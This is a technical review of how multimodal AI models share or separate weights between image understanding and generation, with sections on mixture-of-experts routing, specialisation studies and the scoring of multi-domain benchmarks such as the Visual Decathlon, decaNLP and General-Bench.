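The name's vector passes through the shared layers in order, and the image-generation weights access it through attention at each layer. An edit at layer 14 is too late because too little shared computation remains to convert it into a form those weights can use. An edit at the very start is also less effective, because the vector then encodes little more than the word's identity, and the next layers are not adapted to processing image information there. The edit works best early enough to leave many shared layers but late enough for the name to have acquired some meaning.

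When Qiu and colleagues trained weights to produce the same alignment, the useful range of layers extended further. Applying the training objective at layers 10 to 14 produced recognisable drawings about 80% of the time, compared with only 12% at the last layer. In one run, perfect alignment after the last layer brought no extra transfer. A name and a picture can therefore have matching representations that don't help with drawing.

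How well BAGEL drew objects it had learned to name also depended on which layers were trained. When Qiu and colleagues trained only the shared attention weights on naming, BAGEL named the objects 98% of the time but drew them 8% of the time. When they trained only the shared feed-forward layers, it named the objects just as well and drew them 34% of the time.

They repeated the edit on three other models. It worked on Janus-Pro, again only in the early layers, but had no clear effect at any depth on Lumina-DiMOO or Omni-Diffusion. BAGEL and Janus-Pro understand images through encoders that capture what a picture shows. The other two use codes designed to reconstruct pixels, so their image vectors may not identify an object in a form that image generation can use. BAGEL transferred more in both directions than Janus-Pro, although by Qiu and colleagues' measure, understanding and generation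 share 50% of the main network's weights in BAGEL and 87% in Janus-Pro.

### Harm from continued training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, studied what happens when a trained model keeps learning. They taught four models seven understanding tasks in sequence, from medical images to driving scenes. They also taught the models to generate images of 19 particular people, animals or objects, using six to ten pictures of each, and measured how training on understanding affected generation and vice versa.

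| Model | What the two tasks share | Understanding lost after learning to draw | Prompt-matching lost in personalised drawings after understanding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Image codes and all transformer weights | 3.6 points | 16.5 points |
| Omni-Diffusion | Image codes and all transformer weights | 2.4 points | 10.0 points |
| Janus-Pro | Transformer weights, but not image encoders | Almost none | 4.5 points |
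| BAGEL | Attention between tokens, but not transformer weights | None | Almost none |

Harm decreased as the tasks shared fewer weights. BAGEL's zero in the third column was inevitable, however, because Wang and colleagues changed only its generation weights, which it never uses for understanding. When Qiu and colleagues also updated BAGEL's understanding weights while training it to draw, some of what it learned carried over to the naming task. Training only the weights that one task uses prevents both harm and benefit to the other, so the effect depends on which weights are updated as well as on the architecture.

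Separation also did not stop models from getting worse at drawing earlier concepts as they learned new ones. After 18 more concepts, the score for how well images of the first concept matched their prompt had fallen by 84% to 90% in all the models, including BAGEL.

The models differed in more than how much they share. Chameleon started with much weaker understanding than Janus-Pro or BAGEL. It also received 100 training steps per concept, while those two received 1,000, because Wang and colleagues tuned the settings for each model. Chameleon and Omni-Diffusion share to the same degree, so the difference between them must have another cause, perhaps their different ways of generating images.

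### Why the results seem to conflict

The four studies measure different effects. Wen and colleagues compare finished models, whose training data differ in many ways. Wu, Diao and colleagues hold each task's data fixed and add the other task. Wang and colleagues train on new tasks without continuing the old ones, so some of the harm they measure is ordinary forgetting, which joint training might prevent. Qiu and colleagues test whether knowledge can pass between tasks, but even if it does, a model could lose more from the tasks competing for weights than it gains from the shared knowledge.

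Starting weights can change whether understanding or generation benefits more from the other. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarises earlier controlled studies as showing that understanding helps generation more reliably than generation helps understanding. The large pretraining study from Meta and Oxford also found this, but Wu, Diao and colleagues' dense model showed the opposite. Their model processed image tokens with weights already trained on language, while the pretraining study's network had separate feed-forward layers for images.

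Some of the apparent effects of sharing may come from how images are represented. Janus-Pro shares most of its weights between the tasks but suffered little harm, and in the original Janus experiment, separate encoders were enough to remove the harm to understanding. Omni-Diffusion, which uses reconstruction codes for both tasks, showed no transfer in Qiu and colleagues' editing test and clear harm in Wang and colleagues' study. Both results could occur because the codes contain little information about what a picture shows. But a representation that captures meaning well doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *JUICE* (2026), a model that worked in pretrained representation spaces and trained on a mixture of drawing and captioning scored 48.4 on following prompts, while a drawing-only model scored 51.2, each with its best sampling setting.

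A single experiment could separate these causes by varying them independently. Researchers would start from one language model and one dataset, then train versions with a semantic encoder, reconstruction codes or raw pixels. Each version would have either fully shared weights or separate weights for generated images, with the separate weights either copied from the language model or set randomly at the start. Each of the nine resulting networks would need an understanding-only run, a generation-only run and a joint run, for a total of 27 runs before any repeats. A further joint run in which the model describes the generation data in words would show how much of any gain comes from the extra data.

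Researchers would also have to control for capacity. They could compare the separated network with one shared network that uses the same computation per token, and with another that has the same total number of weights. If changing the encoder removed the harm while the weights stayed shared, the representation would be the cause. If only separating the weights removed it, and a shared network with as many weights did not, the two tasks would need different values of the same weights. If the larger shared network did as well as the separated one, the cause would be too little capacity. Researchers could then teach each trained network a new object through one task and test it on the other, to see whether the design that avoids harm still lets knowledge pass between drawing and understanding.

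## Specialised parts inside a general network

Janus and BAGEL combined understanding and generation with little harm by keeping some weights separate, while text and image tokens still exchanged information through attention. A network can therefore be general as a whole and specialised in its parts, much as a brain has areas for sight and hearing. The practical problem is then to decide which parts to share, and whether a person or the training process should choose them.

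### Early networks with divided parts

In primates, one pathway through the cortex identifies objects and another locates them. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, used small neural networks to test whether this division makes learning easier. The input was a grid with a simple shape in one of several positions. One group of output units indicated the shape and another indicated its position. In some networks, every unit in the middle (hidden) layer fed both groups. In others, some hidden units fed only the shape outputs and the rest fed only the position outputs.

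A hidden unit is more useful for identifying a shape if it responds in the same way wherever the shape appears, and more useful for locating the shape if it responds in the same way whatever the shape is. These requirements conflict, so when a unit is used for both tasks, an error in either one changes its weights and can undo what it learned for the other.

Dividing the hidden units produced more efficient internal representations only when both groups had enough units. A later paper, *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties* (O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues, 1990), adds that the units had to be split in the right proportion. The designer therefore had to know in advance that there were two tasks and roughly how much capacity each needed.

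Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, let the network find the division itself. Their system has several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that gives each expert i a probability pᵢ of handling the current case. One way to train it is to blend the experts' outputs oᵢ and compare the blend with the desired output d:

E = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

With this error, each expert learns to correct whatever the others leave over. A change in one expert shifts the target for all the rest, and many experts end up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues therefore compared each expert's own output with the target:

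E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

Each expert's correction is now its error multiplied by its responsibility, which is the expert's share of the sum inside the logarithm. Suppose two experts start with equal probabilities and have squared errors of 2 and 4 on some case. Their responsibilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the better expert gets the larger correction, 1.03 against 0.54, although its error is smaller. The gating network also learns to send that expert more cases of the same kind, so it comes to specialise in them even if its early advantage was small.

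The test was to distinguish four vowels using two frequency measurements from recordings of 75 speakers. Mixtures of four or eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data to reach a set error, while ordinary networks with a similar number of weights needed 2,200 to 2,400. All of them classified 90% of the vowels from new speakers correctly, so competition made learning faster but no more accurate. The vowels formed two easily confused pairs, and different experts came to specialise in different pairs without being assigned to them. Each run ended with only two or three experts in use.

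Accuracy did improve on a harder version with ten vowels. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991), mixtures misclassified 15.1% of vowels from new speakers, against 23.3% for single networks. With extra information about the speaker, the error rates were 6.2% and 16.1%. This second gap is partly due to the training method, because Nowlan and Hinton trained the mixture in stages, first by type of speaker and then by frequency range, and could not easily do the same with a single network. In a mixture whose gating network received information about the speaker, one expert handled more than 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children.

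### How a mixture of experts works

The experts of 1991 were complete networks. In a modern transformer, they replace only the feed-forward layer of a block, and all tokens still pass through the same attention layer. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, set out the standard procedure, which the network repeats for each token in every such layer:

1. A router multiplies the token's vector x by a small table of learned weights, which gives one score for each expert.
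2. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on.
3. The network keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the others.
4. It runs the chosen experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability: Σ pᵢEᵢ(x).

The table shows this for one token, with four experts, k = 2 and vectors of only two numbers.

| Expert | Router score | Probability | Expert's output | Weighted output |
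|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.558 | (1, 2) | (0.558, 1.116) |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.339 | (3, −1) | (1.016, −0.339) |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.076 | not computed | – |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.028 | not computed | – |

The layer's output is (1.57, 0.78), which the block adds to the token's existing vector. The network stores four experts but runs only two of them for this token. Large models use a much smaller share of their weights. EMO has 14 billion weights and uses about one billion for each token.

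Training changes only the experts that the router chose, and it changes the router too, because the probabilities appear in the output. Experts that the router picks early improve, so it picks them more often, and the others fall idle as they did in the vowel experiments. In a large model, that would waste most of the weights. Developers therefore add a second loss that encourages equal use:

L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

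Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is expert i's share of all selections in a batch, and Pᵢ is its average probability. If all four experts are equally busy, every f and P is 0.25 and L = 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1. If every token in the batch had the scores in the table, experts 1 and 2 would each have half of the selections, and L would be 4 × (0.5 × 0.558 + 0.5 × 0.339) = 1.79. The selections are all-or-nothing and have no useful gradient, so the loss works through the probabilities, pushing each expert's probability down in proportion to how busy the expert is. Some models instead add a bias to each expert's score to steer tokens away from busy experts and towards idle ones.

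### Whether parts specialise without instructions

Networks can also develop specialised parts without a router. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained networks to recognise faces, objects or both. A network trained on one did badly on the other. A network trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in its design required this.

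Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018) found a similar arrangement for sound, but they did so by comparing network designs. Their best network for recognising speech and music shared its early layers and then split into two pathways. The researchers built in the split, so the result shows that separating the later stages can help, but not that training would produce the separation on its own.

Among models of text and images, Tong and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence. They trained a mixture of experts with 13.5 billion weights on one trillion tokens, half of them text and the rest mostly video and captioned images. Each layer has 256 experts and uses 16 per token. To see how the experts divided, Tong and colleagues measured how often the router chose each one for text tokens (R_text) and for image tokens (R_image), and computed

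S = (R_text − R_image) / (R_text + R_image).

An expert that handles 6% of text tokens and 1% of image tokens scores 0.71. Tong and colleagues counted any expert above 0.5 as a text expert and any below −0.5 as a vision expert. Most were text experts, even though the balancing loss encouraged equal use. Text experts dominated the early layers, while the later layers had more vision experts and more experts that served both modalities.

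The vision experts did not specialise further by task. The model used nearly the same experts to caption images as to generate them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. The experts also did not specialise by how noisy the image was during generation. BAGEL may benefit more from separate generation weights because it represents images differently for the two tasks, while Tong and colleagues used SigLIP 2 vectors for both.

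How experts divide between text and images varies between models. *MoEMB* (2026) describes a model in which text and images mostly use different experts in the early layers and increasingly share them in deeper ones. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three released models in *Lit Up but Not Needed*. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL had 983 experts that strongly preferred images and 89 that strongly preferred text, while Google's Gemma-4 had 292 for images and 521 for text.

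How specialised the experts appear also depends on how researchers count tokens. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) classifies each expert by the share of its tokens that are text or images, and finds that many experts process mostly one modality. But a picture produces far more tokens than a question about it. In Ge and colleagues' test data, image tokens outnumbered text tokens 18 to 1, so by this measure 60% of Qwen3-VL's experts seemed to handle almost no text. When Ge and colleagues gave the two modalities equal weight, the figure was 16%.

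Experts specialise less readily by subject. In standard language models, many experts respond to surface features such as prepositions and punctuation, so a task in mathematics or biology draws on most of them. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the quarter of a standard model's experts most relevant to each subject, its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. Keeping only an eighth lowered it by about 15.

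EMO lost only about one and three points in the same tests. During its training, all the tokens in a document were routed to experts from one limited pool. Because a document usually stays on one subject, experts for that subject came to work as a group. This restriction slightly weakened the complete model on tasks that require written answers, where it scored 57.9 against the standard model's 59.7, but it matched the standard model on general knowledge, with 42.8% against 42.4%. Training can thus produce subject specialists that work almost alone, although ordinary training did not produce them.

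### What text and images need from the same network

Specialised parts are worth having only if text and images require different processing. Tong and colleagues first tested whether training on visual data makes a network worse at language. They trained one network on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Perplexity on held-out web pages, where lower is better, fell slightly when they added video without captions but rose when they added captioned images from the web. On a second collection of text that was less like the training data, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone.

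Tong and colleagues blame the captions rather than the images, as do the Meta and Oxford researchers in their later study. The networks trained with video used twice as many tokens as the text-only one, so the result doesn't show that video is a better use of computing power than more text. They also had separate feed-forward layers for text and images, so the finding is that a partly divided network can learn from a lot of video with little or no loss of language ability.

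The modalities also differ in how much data they need as the network grows. Tong and colleagues estimated the best number of weights and the best number of training tokens for a computing budget C. The number of weights grows as Cᵃ, and the number of tokens grows as Cᵇ.

| Network | Modality | Weights (a) | Tokens (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a router | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Without a router | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
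| Mixture of experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Mixture of experts | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 |

With ten times the compute, a network without a router should have about 2.9 times as many weights and 3.4 times as many tokens for text, but 2.3 times as many weights and 4.3 times as many tokens for images. One network can't follow both rules, so developers would have to train it too little on images or too much on text. As the network grows from one billion weights, the image data it needs relative to text rises 14-fold by 100 billion weights and 51-fold by a trillion.

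The fitted exponents do not show why images need more data. One plausible reason is that text contains a huge number of separate facts, names and conventions, each taking up some of the weights, while much of what can be predicted in an image follows from regularities that recur in every scene. Extra weights would then improve predictions sooner for text than for images.

A mixture of experts suits this difference, because the model can have many weights available for text without using them all for each token. In the table, the gap between the first exponents for text and images shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. By the same calculation, the relative need for image data would rise only about fivefold between one billion and 100 billion active weights. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the scale of the experiments.

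The joint mixture of experts also came close to models trained on one modality. At 10²¹ operations, its perplexity on web text was 12.3, against 12.0 for a text-only mixture of experts. Its images were slightly more realistic than those of an image-only mixture of experts, scoring 39.2 against 39.8 (lower is better).

### Which parts to share

Current designs differ in how much of each transformer block the modalities share. The table sets out the main options.

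| Design | Do tokens attend across modalities? | Attention weights | Feed-forward weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared transformer | Yes | Shared | Shared |
| Separate feed-forward layers | Yes | Shared | Separate |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Shared | Router chooses for each token |
| Mixture-of-Transformers | Yes | Separate | Separate |
| Separate networks with an interface | No | Separate | Separate |

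Full sharing can work well when the modalities have much in common. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sharing Work?*, trained a single encoder on images, video and sound, with separate converters only at the input. They report that joint training tended to improve performance on each modality compared with separate training, and that combining gradients from all the data types in each update was important for stability. However, the encoder only has to match its inputs with text descriptions, so it avoids the conflict between understanding and generation.

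Tong and colleagues found that giving text and images separate feed-forward layers lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and slightly raised the score for how well generated pictures followed their prompts, from 0.45 to 0.47. Each token still used the same amount of computation, but the divided network had 2.3 billion weights in total, against 1.5 billion for the shared one, so greater capacity could explain some of the gain. Sharing attention also seems to help. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that most of the benefit of joint training disappeared when text and images no longer shared it.

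The Mixture-of-Transformers goes further than separate feed-forward layers. *Mixture of Looped Modalities* (2026) describes it as a design in which each token passes only through the weights of its own modality, but attention still runs over the whole sequence. An image token computes its query with image weights and a word computes its key with text weights, so the two sets of weights must be trained to match. According to the paper, this design, which BAGEL uses, matches the performance of fully shared transformers with a fraction of their pretraining compute. The paper proposes letting each modality pass through the layers a different number of times, so that the amount of processing can differ as well as the weights.

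Tong and colleagues compared a mixture of experts with a Mixture-of-Transformers and with a network that separated only the feed-forward layers. The mixture of experts did best on both text and images, with a perplexity of 12.49 and a prompt score of 0.63. They take this as a reason to let the network learn its own division of labour, and cite Sutton's bitter lesson. All the networks used equal data and computation per token, but the mixture of experts stored far more weights. In a separate series of tests, adding experts steadily improved results even when the number used per token stayed the same. One version in that series had 32 experts and 2.3 billion weights, as many weights as the network with separate feed-forward layers. Comparing those two would show how much of the advantage comes from learned routing.

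Designers can also combine a fixed division with a learned one. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) gives each modality one expert that is always active and selects each token's other experts from a common pool. Tong and colleagues tested a similar arrangement and found a perplexity of 14.785 with one permanent expert per modality, 14.794 with one shared by all tokens and 14.802 with none. The three designs ranked in the same order on their other text and image measures, but the differences are tiny.

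In the most specialised designs, separate networks can be joined only through an interface. Sun and colleagues describe systems that train an encoder for each modality and then align its outputs with a fixed common space. Such systems can match a sound with a picture, but each encoder has to learn shared concepts separately.

### One network or several specialists under one name

A sceptic could say that experts used by only one modality are separate specialist models stored in one file. Routing statistics reveal many such experts, but because they record only where tokens go, they can't show whether the network's performance depends on those experts.

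Ge and colleagues tested whether networks need specialised experts by removing experts from Qwen3-VL, Gemma-4 and Moonshot's Kimi-VL. They first identified experts selected at least ten times as often for image tokens as for text tokens. Qwen3-VL had 727 such experts, 12% of its total, and they accounted for a quarter of all selections for image tokens. The researchers then blocked these experts, so that tokens went to the next-ranked experts instead. In other experiments, they switched off every expert, but only for image tokens or only for text tokens. The table gives the change in average accuracy on five tests with images, in percentage points.

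| Model | Image-only experts blocked | All experts off for image tokens | All experts off for text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | −0.8 | −3.0 | −45 |
| Kimi-VL | +1.8 | −2.0 | −37 |
| Gemma-4 | −1.0 | −25.5 | −37 |

Blocking the image-only experts barely changed performance. In Qwen3-VL, blocking the same number of experts at random had a larger effect, lowering its score by 2.4 points. The image-only experts did process detailed parts of pictures and produce outputs of normal size, but other experts could replace them.

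Qwen3-VL depended much more on 424 experts that images and text both used heavily. Blocking them lowered its score on eight image tests by 31.5 points. Almost all of this drop came from blocking them for text tokens, where the model processes the question and works out the answer. Blocking them for text tokens also lowered its score on a science test without images by 22 points. If the model were a pair of specialists, one for images and one for text, the parts that matter for images could fail without affecting text.

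Much of the apparent specialisation in Kimi-VL was a side effect of load balancing. When Ge and colleagues removed the bias that spreads tokens among its experts, the number of image-only experts fell from 144 to 53, and accuracy changed by no more than the noise in the tests. Image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, so spreading them over experts that text rarely uses is an easy way to balance the load.

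The sceptic still has a point about the image encoder, which is a specialised part of these systems. Qwen3-VL could answer most questions about images even when no experts processed the image tokens, so the encoder had probably done much of the visual recognition already. The exceptions were tests that required reading text in images, where accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points. Gemma-4 depends much more on its experts for image tokens, and Ge and colleagues do not know why. It represents a picture with at most 280 tokens, while the other two models use up to 1,280 and 1,024, so each token may need more processing. All three models interpret images but do not generate them, and a network that does both might rely more on its image experts.

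Three measurements would be a better way to tell whether a design is one network than its name or a map of its routing, neither of which settles the question.

**Shared parameters.** The first is the proportion of weights that both modalities use. Tong and colleagues' network with separate feed-forward layers has 2.3 billion weights, and each token uses 1.5 billion of them. The two modalities must therefore share about 0.7 billion weights, and each has another 0.8 billion of its own. In a mixture of experts, both modalities can in principle use nearly all the experts, so the number of shared weights should depend on how often each modality uses each expert.

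**Effects of removing parts.** If removing one part of the network harms performance only on images and removing another harms it only on text, the two parts are specialists. A part whose removal harms both belongs to a common core. Researchers should compare each removal with the removal of a random set of parts of the same size. They should also test removing whole groups of parts, because a network with many interchangeable experts can lose any one of them without visible effect.

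**Transfer between parts.** The last test is whether training a network on one modality or task changes what it can do in another. Tong and colleagues trained networks on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images. With each of these mixtures, the network answered image questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of image questions. They found a similar effect in robot navigation, where training on half navigation data and half general video worked better than training on the same total amount of navigation data alone. Specialised data are usually scarce and repetitive, which may have limited the networks trained only on them. Even so, the network, which had separate feed-forward layers for text and images, learned most of what was useful from other kinds of data.

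These measurements can conflict. BAGEL shares fewer of its weights than Janus-Pro, but it showed more transfer in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. When they conflict, transfer should count most, because it is the main reason to share weights.

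## What multi-domain benchmarks have measured

Measuring transfer directly requires training a second model without the other domains, which usually takes too much compute for a large model. Benchmarks instead test existing models on tasks from many domains and combine the results. Their designers must decide how much of a network entrants have to share across tasks, how to combine scores measured in different units, and which specialist models to use for comparison. Designers have made these choices very differently since 2017, and the choices heavily affect how well general models appear to perform.

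### Ten kinds of picture

*Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters* (Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi, 2017) introduced the Visual Decathlon, a set of ten image classification problems. ImageNet is the largest. The others cover aircraft, everyday objects, pedestrians, textures, traffic signs, flowers, handwritten characters, house numbers and human actions, and the smallest has about 2,000 training images. Entrants may train only on the supplied data. They may use ten separate networks that share no weights, but researchers report the total number of weights beside the score. The network receives the name of the dataset each test image comes from.

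An error rate of 5% would be poor on traffic signs and extraordinary on ImageNet at the low resolution of this benchmark. The score therefore measures the error E_d on each dataset against a cut-off:

S = Σ 1000 · (max{0, E_d^max − E_d} / E_d^max)²

The cut-off E_d^max is twice the error of a baseline network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on dataset d. The baseline scores 250 points on each dataset, or 2,500 in total. A perfect entry would score 10,000, and an entry scores zero on any dataset where its error is at or above the cut-off.

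Rebuffi and colleagues say that this score emphasises consistency, but the formula can favour uneven results. Suppose two datasets each have a baseline error of 10% and so a cut-off of 20%. A model with 10% error on both scores 250 points for each, or 500 in total. A model with errors of 4% and 16% has the same average error but scores 640 and 40, or 680 in total. Because of the square, each equal cut in error adds more points than the last. Compared with the baseline, a complete failure on one dataset loses 250 points and a perfect result gains 750, enough to offset three failures.

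The score penalises a model for falling behind on easy datasets, which barely affects average accuracy. One network in the study shared all its parameters across datasets except the output layers and some scaling and shifting values. Its average accuracy was higher than that of ten separate networks trained from scratch (71.8% against 70.3%), but its score was lower (1,363 against 1,625). On the house-number dataset, where the baseline made few errors, it earned 21 points and the separate network earned 261.

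The main entry used residual adapters, which are small domain-specific layers in a network that all domains otherwise share. Each shared layer slides 3×3 filters across the picture. The adapter after it takes x, the C numbers that describe each location, and computes x + αx, where α is a C×C table of weights for the current domain. If α is zero, the adapter has no effect. With C = 256, a pair of shared layers has about 1.18 million weights and its adapters have about 134,000, so each domain adds about 11% and ten domains roughly double the size of the network.

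| Method | Total weights, relative to one network | Average accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks trained from scratch | 10 | 70.3% | 1,625 |
| Frozen ImageNet network with new output layers | 1 | 54.3% | 544 |
| Ten fine-tuned networks (baseline) | 10 | 76.5% | 2,500 |
| Frozen ImageNet network with adapters | 2 | 76.9% | 2,621 |
| Adapters, followed by joint training of all weights | 2 | 77.2% | 2,643 |

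The adapters did slightly better than ten fine-tuned networks with a fifth of the weights. To do so, they needed a stronger penalty on the adapter weights (α) for small datasets, which raised accuracy on flowers from 66.2% to 81.7%. Training the shared weights on all ten datasets added only 22 points to the total score. That final version beat the baseline on five datasets and trailed it on the other five, which the total score doesn't show.

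The fine-tuned networks and the ones trained from scratch had the same design and size, so comparing their results in the table also measures transfer. Starting from ImageNet helped on seven of the nine other datasets, but training from scratch did better on handwritten characters and house numbers. Fine-tuning also lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from about 60% to 27% after training on flowers and to 0.2% after training on house numbers, which is why the baseline needs ten networks.

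Small changes in training can move the score more than a new design does. Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2018) retrained the fine-tuning baseline in *Efficient parametrization of multi-domain deep neural networks*, and its score rose from 2,500 to 3,096, although its average accuracy rose by less than half a point. About 529 of the 596 extra points came from traffic signs, where accuracy rose from 97.5% to 99.4%, removing three-quarters of the errors. Rebuffi and colleagues also rebuilt their adapters from the year before, which scored 516 points higher with the same average accuracy of 77.17%.

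Their new design put each adapter beside a shared filter instead of after it. It scored 3,412 against the stronger baseline's 3,096, with gains of three to four percentage points on aircraft, textures and flowers. But on a separate collection of more than two million scenes, fine-tuning the whole network reached 51.1%, compared with 47.2% for adapters. Frozen shared weights seem to help when a domain has little data and hurt when it has plenty. The researchers say their method "does not result in a single, universal neural network", since every domain keeps some weights of its own. The decathlon therefore shows that image domains can share most of their weights, but it doesn't establish the strong form of the weights claim.

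### Ten language tasks as questions

In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) required one network with no task-specific parts to handle ten language tasks. Their benchmark, decaNLP, turns every task into question answering, and the question alone identifies the task. For sentiment analysis, the network receives a film review and is asked whether it is positive or negative. For translation, it receives an English sentence and is asked for the German version. The network produces each word of its answer by copying it from the text or the question, or by choosing it from a vocabulary.

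Each task has its own metric, scored from 0 to 100, and the decaScore is the sum of the ten scores. McCann and colleagues trained the same architecture on each task separately and on all ten together. They trained the joint network on question answering alone before adding the other tasks. Of the staged schedules they tried, only this one improved on mixing all the tasks from the start.

| Task | Ten separate networks | One joint network |
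|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| English–German translation | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Summarisation | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Sentiment | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Identifying who did what to whom | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Extracting unfamiliar relations | 15.6 | 34.7 |
| Tracking a restaurant booking dialogue | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 72.6 | 58.7 |
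| Resolving pronouns | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Total | 586.1 | 571.7 |

McCann and colleagues don't report a total score for the separate networks, because such a collection would also need a way to choose between them. Adding the separate scores anyway shows that the joint network came within 2.5% of their total with a tenth of the combined weights, since each separate network was as large as the joint one. But the joint network scored lower on seven tasks, and a large gain on relation extraction offsets much of that loss. Without that task, the gap in total score grows from 14.4 points to 33.5.

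That gain came on the task that most needs generalisation, because the relations in the test don't appear in training. The joint network could also classify reviews when the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry", probably because it had learned to copy its answer from the question. Without further training, it classified 82.1% of Amazon reviews and 80.8% of Yelp reviews correctly, although its sentiment data consisted of film reviews.

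Adding the ten measures is an implicit choice to weight them equally. But losing ten points in translation, where these networks scored about 25 at best, is far more serious than losing ten in sentiment. The pronoun task has only 82 validation examples, so each one counts for 1.2 points, as much as 129 examples in question answering.

Pretrained language models soon changed the comparison. *Unifying Question Answering, Text Classification, and Regression* (2019) started from such models and recast several kinds of task as selecting a span of text. Extra training on classification could then improve question answering, and vice versa. The models were trained on the tasks in sequence, so this doesn't show that one network can handle all of them at once without loss. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) later used decaNLP's questions to study interference between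 tasks.

Current chatbots accept all ten decaNLP tasks as ordinary requests, so the benchmark's format has become the usual way to use a language model. Clean comparisons between joint and separate training have largely disappeared, because a specialist model for sentiment or translation is now often a general language model with some further training and shares much of the same general knowledge. Comparing it with a generalist measures the value of the further training but provides little evidence about whether learning many tasks together helped or harmed performance.

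### A separate network for every dataset

*MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested the architecture claim on a collection of 15 datasets from six research areas, including hospital records, robot sensors, stock prices, app screens and videos of people being sarcastic. The datasets contain ten modalities, and each task combines at least two inputs. Liang and colleagues tried 20 methods of combining modalities and trained a new network for each dataset, so no weights had to be shared across domains. They kept the training procedure the same across methods, which earlier comparisons had often failed to do.

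No method tested in 2021 was best on every dataset. A method that searches automatically for a good architecture did well on the film and digit datasets it was designed for, but not on hospital records. A transformer for combining speech, video and text did very well at recognising emotions but struggled with finance and robotics. The most dependable method was one of the simplest, though it was not the best on any dataset. It processes each modality with its own network and joins the results just before the prediction.

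Methods from outside a research area nevertheless beat the previous best result on nine of the 15 datasets. Many of these methods had probably never been tried in that area. On five of the nine datasets, the improvement was no larger than the variation that Liang and colleagues report for the scores, so the evidence that methods work well outside their original fields is weaker than the count of nine suggests.

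Liang and colleagues also ran a small test of shared weights, training one model on four datasets about emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm. Accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.9% on the largest dataset but fell from 75.2% to 70.8% on a smaller one, so even closely related datasets could interfere with each other.

Five years later, *Fusion Anything* (2026) again found no specialised method that was consistently best, across 18 datasets. It also introduced a general model whose weights stay fixed after training on artificial multimodal tasks. For each new dataset, the model receives some labelled examples in its context and predicts the rest. It performed comparably to methods trained on each dataset. This suggests that, at least for predictions of this kind, one pretrained model can perform well across many datasets, which no single method could do in 2021.

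### Five levels of generality

*On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced General-Bench, a far larger benchmark with over 700 tasks and about 325,800 test examples, and evaluated more than 100 models. The tasks involve understanding and generation across images, video, sound, 3D data and language. Each entry must be one model, but it may contain any number of specialised parts, and agents that combine several programs also qualify. The benchmark therefore doesn't separate the claim that one set of weights can handle many domains from the claim that one system can.

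The scoring scheme, General-Level, has five levels. Fei (2025), in a talk also titled *On Path to Multimodal Generalist*, explains them as follows:

- **Level 1** is for specialists, which set the reference score on each task.
- **Level 2** is for generalists, with a score that averages their results on understanding and generation.
- **Level 3** counts a task only if the generalist outscores the best specialist on it.
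- **Level 4** takes the harmonic mean of the results on understanding and generation.
- **Level 5** also requires the model to beat language specialists on language tasks.

The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b). For the same average, it is lower when the two scores are further apart. Scores of 40 for understanding and 10 for generation average 25, but their harmonic mean is 16. If either score is zero, the harmonic mean is zero, so a model that can't produce images, sound or other media can't reach Level 4, however well it understands them.

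Okonkwo's *GPT-4V Only Reaches Level-2?* placed most models at Level 2 in December 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, which covered many tasks but rarely beat the specialists. Newer open models such as Qwen2-VL-72B reached Level 3. Only a few, including Mini-Gemini, Vitron-V1 and Emu2-37B, reached Level 4, with very low scores, and none reached Level 5. These models are now old, so their placements are weak evidence about current systems. In June 2025, Fei reported that Level 5 was still empty.

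Fei and colleagues interpret the higher levels as degrees of synergy, meaning that learning one task or modality improves another. They didn't measure synergy directly because, as they explain in General-Level's *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM*, retraining every entrant on separate tasks was impractical. Instead, they assumed that a generalist with more synergy is more likely to beat specialists, and took each such win as evidence of synergy.

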